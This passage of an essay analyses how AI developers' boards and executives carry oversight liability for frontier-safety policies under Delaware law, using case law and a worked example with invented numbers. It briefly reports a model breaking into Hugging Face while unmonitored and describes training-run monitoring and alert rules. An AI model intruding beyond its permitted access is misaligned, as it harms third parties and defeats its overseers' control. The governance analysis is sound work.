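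The rewrite continued into the autumn. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. The announcements on its *Safety* page from October 7 to November 9 include no new Preparedness Framework. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls from training to release.

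Under the 2025 rules, the chief executive can approve the new version without a board vote. OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide safety questions, but it is less clear that this restriction applies when the chief executive decides alone. The Safety and Security Committee can ask for the draft. If its members study it, question the staff and press for changes, they will have much the same evidence of good faith as a board that voted. If they receive it and make no comment, there will be a record that they knew about the change and had the power to stop it.

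The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so a stockholder inspecting the company's records might have trouble getting papers that only the committee received. That would help directors who had ignored a warning but hurt those who needed the papers to prove they had acted. It would not change what directors knew, because a director who sits on both boards and learns of a danger while serving on one also knows about it when serving on the other.

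Directors who depend on briefings also depend on the staff who prepare them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, directors should not have to learn from a newspaper that the group assessing catastrophic risks may have changed. They could ask management to tell them before it reorganises the staff who prepare their briefings.

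### What directors keep if they decline

Directors who decline to adopt the policy still have the duty under *Marchand* to monitor mission-critical risks, and they cannot assign it to the chief executive. They can let executives write the policy, run the tests and decide on releases, as long as the board has a way to find out whether the work is happening.

Directors who leave the policy to management also still know what they are told in briefings. Suppose an executive tells the board that staff released a model without a required safeguard against biological weapons. A director who never voted on the policy now knows about the breach, just as one who voted on it does. She can say that she regarded it as an operational matter that management was handling. That might be a reasonable answer if the missing safeguard was minor and management was already fixing the problem, but it would be a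 poor one if the report described a serious danger to life and nobody had a plan.

Directors who leave the policy to management avoid some of the evidence that formal adoption creates, but they give up the protection that comes with making a decision. If the chief executive loosens the policy in March and the directors hear about it in June, the business judgment rule would help them defend their failure to intervene only if they had considered the change and decided to leave it in place.

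Directors who prefer to leave the policy to management should therefore decide to do so openly. They might conclude that they lack the technical knowledge to approve each revision, or that executives must be able to change a safeguard overnight. If they also arrange quarterly reports and prompt notice of serious breaches, they have chosen how to oversee the company, and *Caremark* left the design of a reporting system largely to the board's judgment. An email in which a director declines to adopt the policy because "we're better off not knowing" would be strong evidence for a plaintiff.

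### What moves to the executives

Officers of a Delaware company owe it the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. In January 2023, the Court of Chancery confirmed that these include a duty of oversight. It did so in an earlier ruling in the McDonald's sexual harassment case, on a claim against David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and report serious problems upward. A chief executive's area is the whole company. Officers may also have to report especially serious warnings from outside their areas.

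A developer's head of safety would therefore need a way to learn about failed tests and would have to report the serious ones. The general counsel would have a similar duty for breaches of SB 53. A plaintiff who brings an oversight claim against an officer must prove bad faith, just as in a claim against a director. In *Segway v. Cai* (2023), the company sued its former president for allegedly ignoring problems with customers and finances. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because these were ordinary business problems and the company had not shown bad faith.

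Executives are more exposed than directors to claims of carelessness, because a charter can exculpate directors but not executives in a derivative suit. If a chief executive approves a dangerous release without reading the test results, and a court finds this grossly negligent, he could owe the company damages. Directors who voted for the release just as carelessly would normally owe nothing. A chief executive therefore has a personal reason to want the board to adopt the policy and approve changes to it, although a vote would not protect him if he had misled the directors to get it.

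Stockholders have difficulty suing only the executives, because a board that faces no serious risk of liability itself is usually fit to decide whether the company should sue. The court found the claim against Fairhurst adequate, but dismissed it after dismissing the claims against the directors, because the stockholders had not first asked the board to sue. Boards seldom sue their own chief executives, but a new owner might, and so might a bankruptcy trustee, who takes over the company's claims and does not need the old board's permission. An AI accident large enough to bankrupt a developer would therefore put its executives at greater risk of being sued.

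This exposure also makes executives unlikely to withhold bad news to protect the directors. Reporting a problem to the board is one of the best ways for an officer to show that he acted in good faith. If directors decline to adopt the policy in the hope of hearing less, a well-advised head of safety may send them written warnings anyway.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers can show how the arrangements compare. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of a serious incident, every serious incident leads to an oversight suit, and a suit that survives dismissal costs $100 million in settlement and legal fees. The expected yearly cost is then $5 million multiplied by the chance that the suit survives.

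| Arrangement | Chance the suit survives | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No board oversight | 40% | $2 million |
| Briefings only | 8% | $400,000 |
| Adopted policy, board follows up | 5% | $250,000 |
| Adopted policy, board ignores a reported breach | 50% | $2.5 million |

On these numbers, moving from no oversight to briefings saves $1.6 million a year, while moving from briefings to an adopted policy that the board follows up on saves only another $150,000. A board that adopts a policy and then ignores a report does worse than one that exercises no oversight.

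Directors deciding whether to adopt cannot be sure how they will behave later. Let *q* be the chance that, when an incident happens, the adopting board turns out to have ignored a report of the breach behind it. The suit's chance of survival is then

0.05 × (1 − *q*) + 0.50 × *q* = 0.05 + 0.45*q*.

Adoption carries less liability than briefings if this is below 0.08, so *q* must be below 0.03 ÷ 0.45, or about 6.7%. Adoption carries less liability than no oversight if the result is below 0.40, so *q* must be below 0.35 ÷ 0.45, or about 78%. A board with no oversight would therefore reduce its liability by adopting a policy even if it expected to follow the policy rather badly. A board that already receives good briefings would need to be confident that it would ignore the relevant report less than about one time in fifteen.

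Both limits depend heavily on the chances that a suit survives, especially the small gap between 5% and 8%. The yearly chance of an incident and the cost of a suit do not affect either limit, as long as they are the same under every arrangement.

| Change to the example | Adoption beats briefings if *q* is below | Adoption beats no oversight if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 78% |
| With briefings, the suit survives 12% of the time | 15.6% | 78% |
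| With an adopted policy that the board follows up, it survives 7% of the time | 2.3% | 77% |
| With an ignored breach, it survives 80% of the time | 4.0% | 47% |
| A surviving suit over an ignored breach costs $300 million | 2.1% | 24% |

If following up on an adopted policy gives directors no better chance of getting a lawsuit dismissed than briefings do, adoption cannot reduce their liability below that of a briefed board. No study has measured these chances, so the choice between adoption and briefings is closer than the figures make it look. Adoption's advantage over no oversight depends much less on the assumptions.

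### What the simple version leaves out

The example is unfair to adoption in one respect, because it assumes that briefed directors never ignore a report. The 8% is better read as an average. Suppose that a suit survives 7% of the time against a briefed board that was attentive, and 45% of the time against one that ignored a breach. If boards that adopt the policy and boards that are only briefed are equally likely to ignore a report, adoption is cheaper when *q* is below about 29%. Much of the danger in the original example comes from neglecting a known problem, which directors can also do without voting on a policy.

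But a board that adopts the policy will probably receive more reports and so have more chances to neglect one. A board that receives ten reports of breaches a year, and has a 1% chance of ignoring each, has nearly a 10% chance of ignoring at least one. Most of those lapses would never matter in court, because the breach would be unrelated to any later incident.

Ignoring a breach also makes an incident more likely, so adoption is riskier for careless boards. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident is 5% when an adopting board follows up on breaches and 15% when it ignores one. Adoption then exposes directors to less expected liability than briefings only if the board ignores a breach in fewer than about 2% of years.

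Adoption may change the chance of an incident in other ways. If directors read the reports and make management repair weak safeguards, the chance might fall from 5% to 4%. Adoption would then cost less than briefings as long as *q* was below about 11%. If the vote gave everyone false confidence and the chance rose to 6%, the limit on *q* would fall to 3.7%.

These effects matter far more to the company than the litigation does. If an incident costs a developer $2 billion in lost business and compensation, lowering its yearly chance by one percentage point saves $20 million a year on average. That is more than 130 times the $150,000 difference in expected legal costs between briefings and a well-run adopted policy, and the $20 million leaves out harm to people outside the company. Insurers would also pay much of the cost of a suit, so the directors' personal share of the $150,000 would usually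 be small. A director who thinks adoption would make the models even slightly safer, or slightly less safe, should give that belief more weight than the difference in legal costs.

### Narrower promises

Directors who adopt a policy can reduce the risk of ignoring a breach by choosing one that the company will breach less often, and the most direct way to do that is to promise less. A policy could require tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks but not for manipulation, or could apply only to models released to the public. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use.

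A narrow rule gives no protection against dangers outside it. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, rather than on every training run or test in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face was not monitored because the company had underestimated its abilities. If a board-approved policy had required monitoring only for the work the company then considered riskiest, the intrusion would still have happened without anyone breaching the policy.

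Broad monitoring rules take a lot of computing power. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a set level of capability. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A board that adopted such a broad rule would need to be willing to fund the extra computing power, because executives short of it would have a strong reason to ask for exceptions or to skip the monitoring without asking.

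Narrowing the policy to avoid lawsuits can cost a company more than it saves. In the example above, suppose that a narrower policy lowers *q* from 8% to 4%. The expected cost of litigation falls from $430,000 to $340,000 a year. But if the same change raises the yearly chance of a $2 billion incident by a tenth of a percentage point, expected losses from incidents rise by $2 million a year.

### Goals in place of commitments

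A board can also replace firm promises with goals. OpenAI describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as "an aspirational north star", so it could fall well short of that goal without breaking a promise. Google DeepMind similarly keeps the freedom to choose specific safeguards when a model reaches a danger level, since it cannot always predict which ones will be appropriate. Flexibility is sensible where the science is unsettled, because a detailed promise might commit the company to a test that no longer works.

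A policy made up entirely of goals gives staff less to rely on when a launch date approaches. An engineer who can show that company policy forbids a release without a particular safeguard is in a stronger position than one who can only say that the company hoped to have it. Outsiders also find it harder to check whether the company is keeping its word. Directors lose some legal protection too, because staff have no clear events to report to the board.

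The board can keep some of the benefit of a commitment by attaching a firm reporting duty to an uncertain goal. For example, the company could aim to complete a safety case before every large training run, and promise to tell the directors in writing whenever it starts a run without one. The directors could then decide whether to let the run continue, and engineers would not have to achieve something that may be impossible.

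### A set procedure for exceptions

An exceptions procedure lets the company depart from a commitment without breaking or rewriting the policy. OpenAI's framework contains a limited version. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that experts on AI safety and security were divided over the revision containing this clause.

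A board could write a more general procedure, for example one that lets the chief executive suspend a requirement for thirty days if she records the reason, names a substitute safeguard and tells the directors within two days. Any extension would need a board vote. The records would then show a skipped test as an authorised decision, with a person responsible for it and an end date, rather than as an ignored breach.

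Exceptions can weaken safety gradually. If the chief executive approves twenty in a year, all for the same test, the company has loosened its policy without a board decision. Directors can guard against this by asking for a running count and treating repeated exceptions as a proposal to change the rule. They also need to check whether the company's published framework under SB 53 includes the exception procedure. If it does, a company that uses the procedure properly is probably complying with its framework. If the procedure appears only in an internal document, skipping the test would violate California law even with the board's permission.

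### Dividing the policy between the board and management

Directors could split responsibility for the policy with executives. The board would adopt a short document that sets the danger levels, the safeguards each level requires, the reports the board receives and the procedure for exceptions. Executives would be responsible for the manuals that explain how to run each test.

OpenAI's new monitoring system includes the kind of rule that belongs in a manual rather than a board policy. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within thirty minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. Staff will sometimes miss that deadline, and each delay would breach the directors' own standard if the board had adopted the rule as policy. With the rule in a manual, the board could receive a monthly figure for late responses and step in when it rose.

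The weakness of this division is that executives can change a manual without a vote. They could extend the limit from thirty minutes to three hours without altering the policy that the board adopted. The short document should therefore require management to tell the directors about any manual change that weakens or slows a safeguard before the change takes effect.
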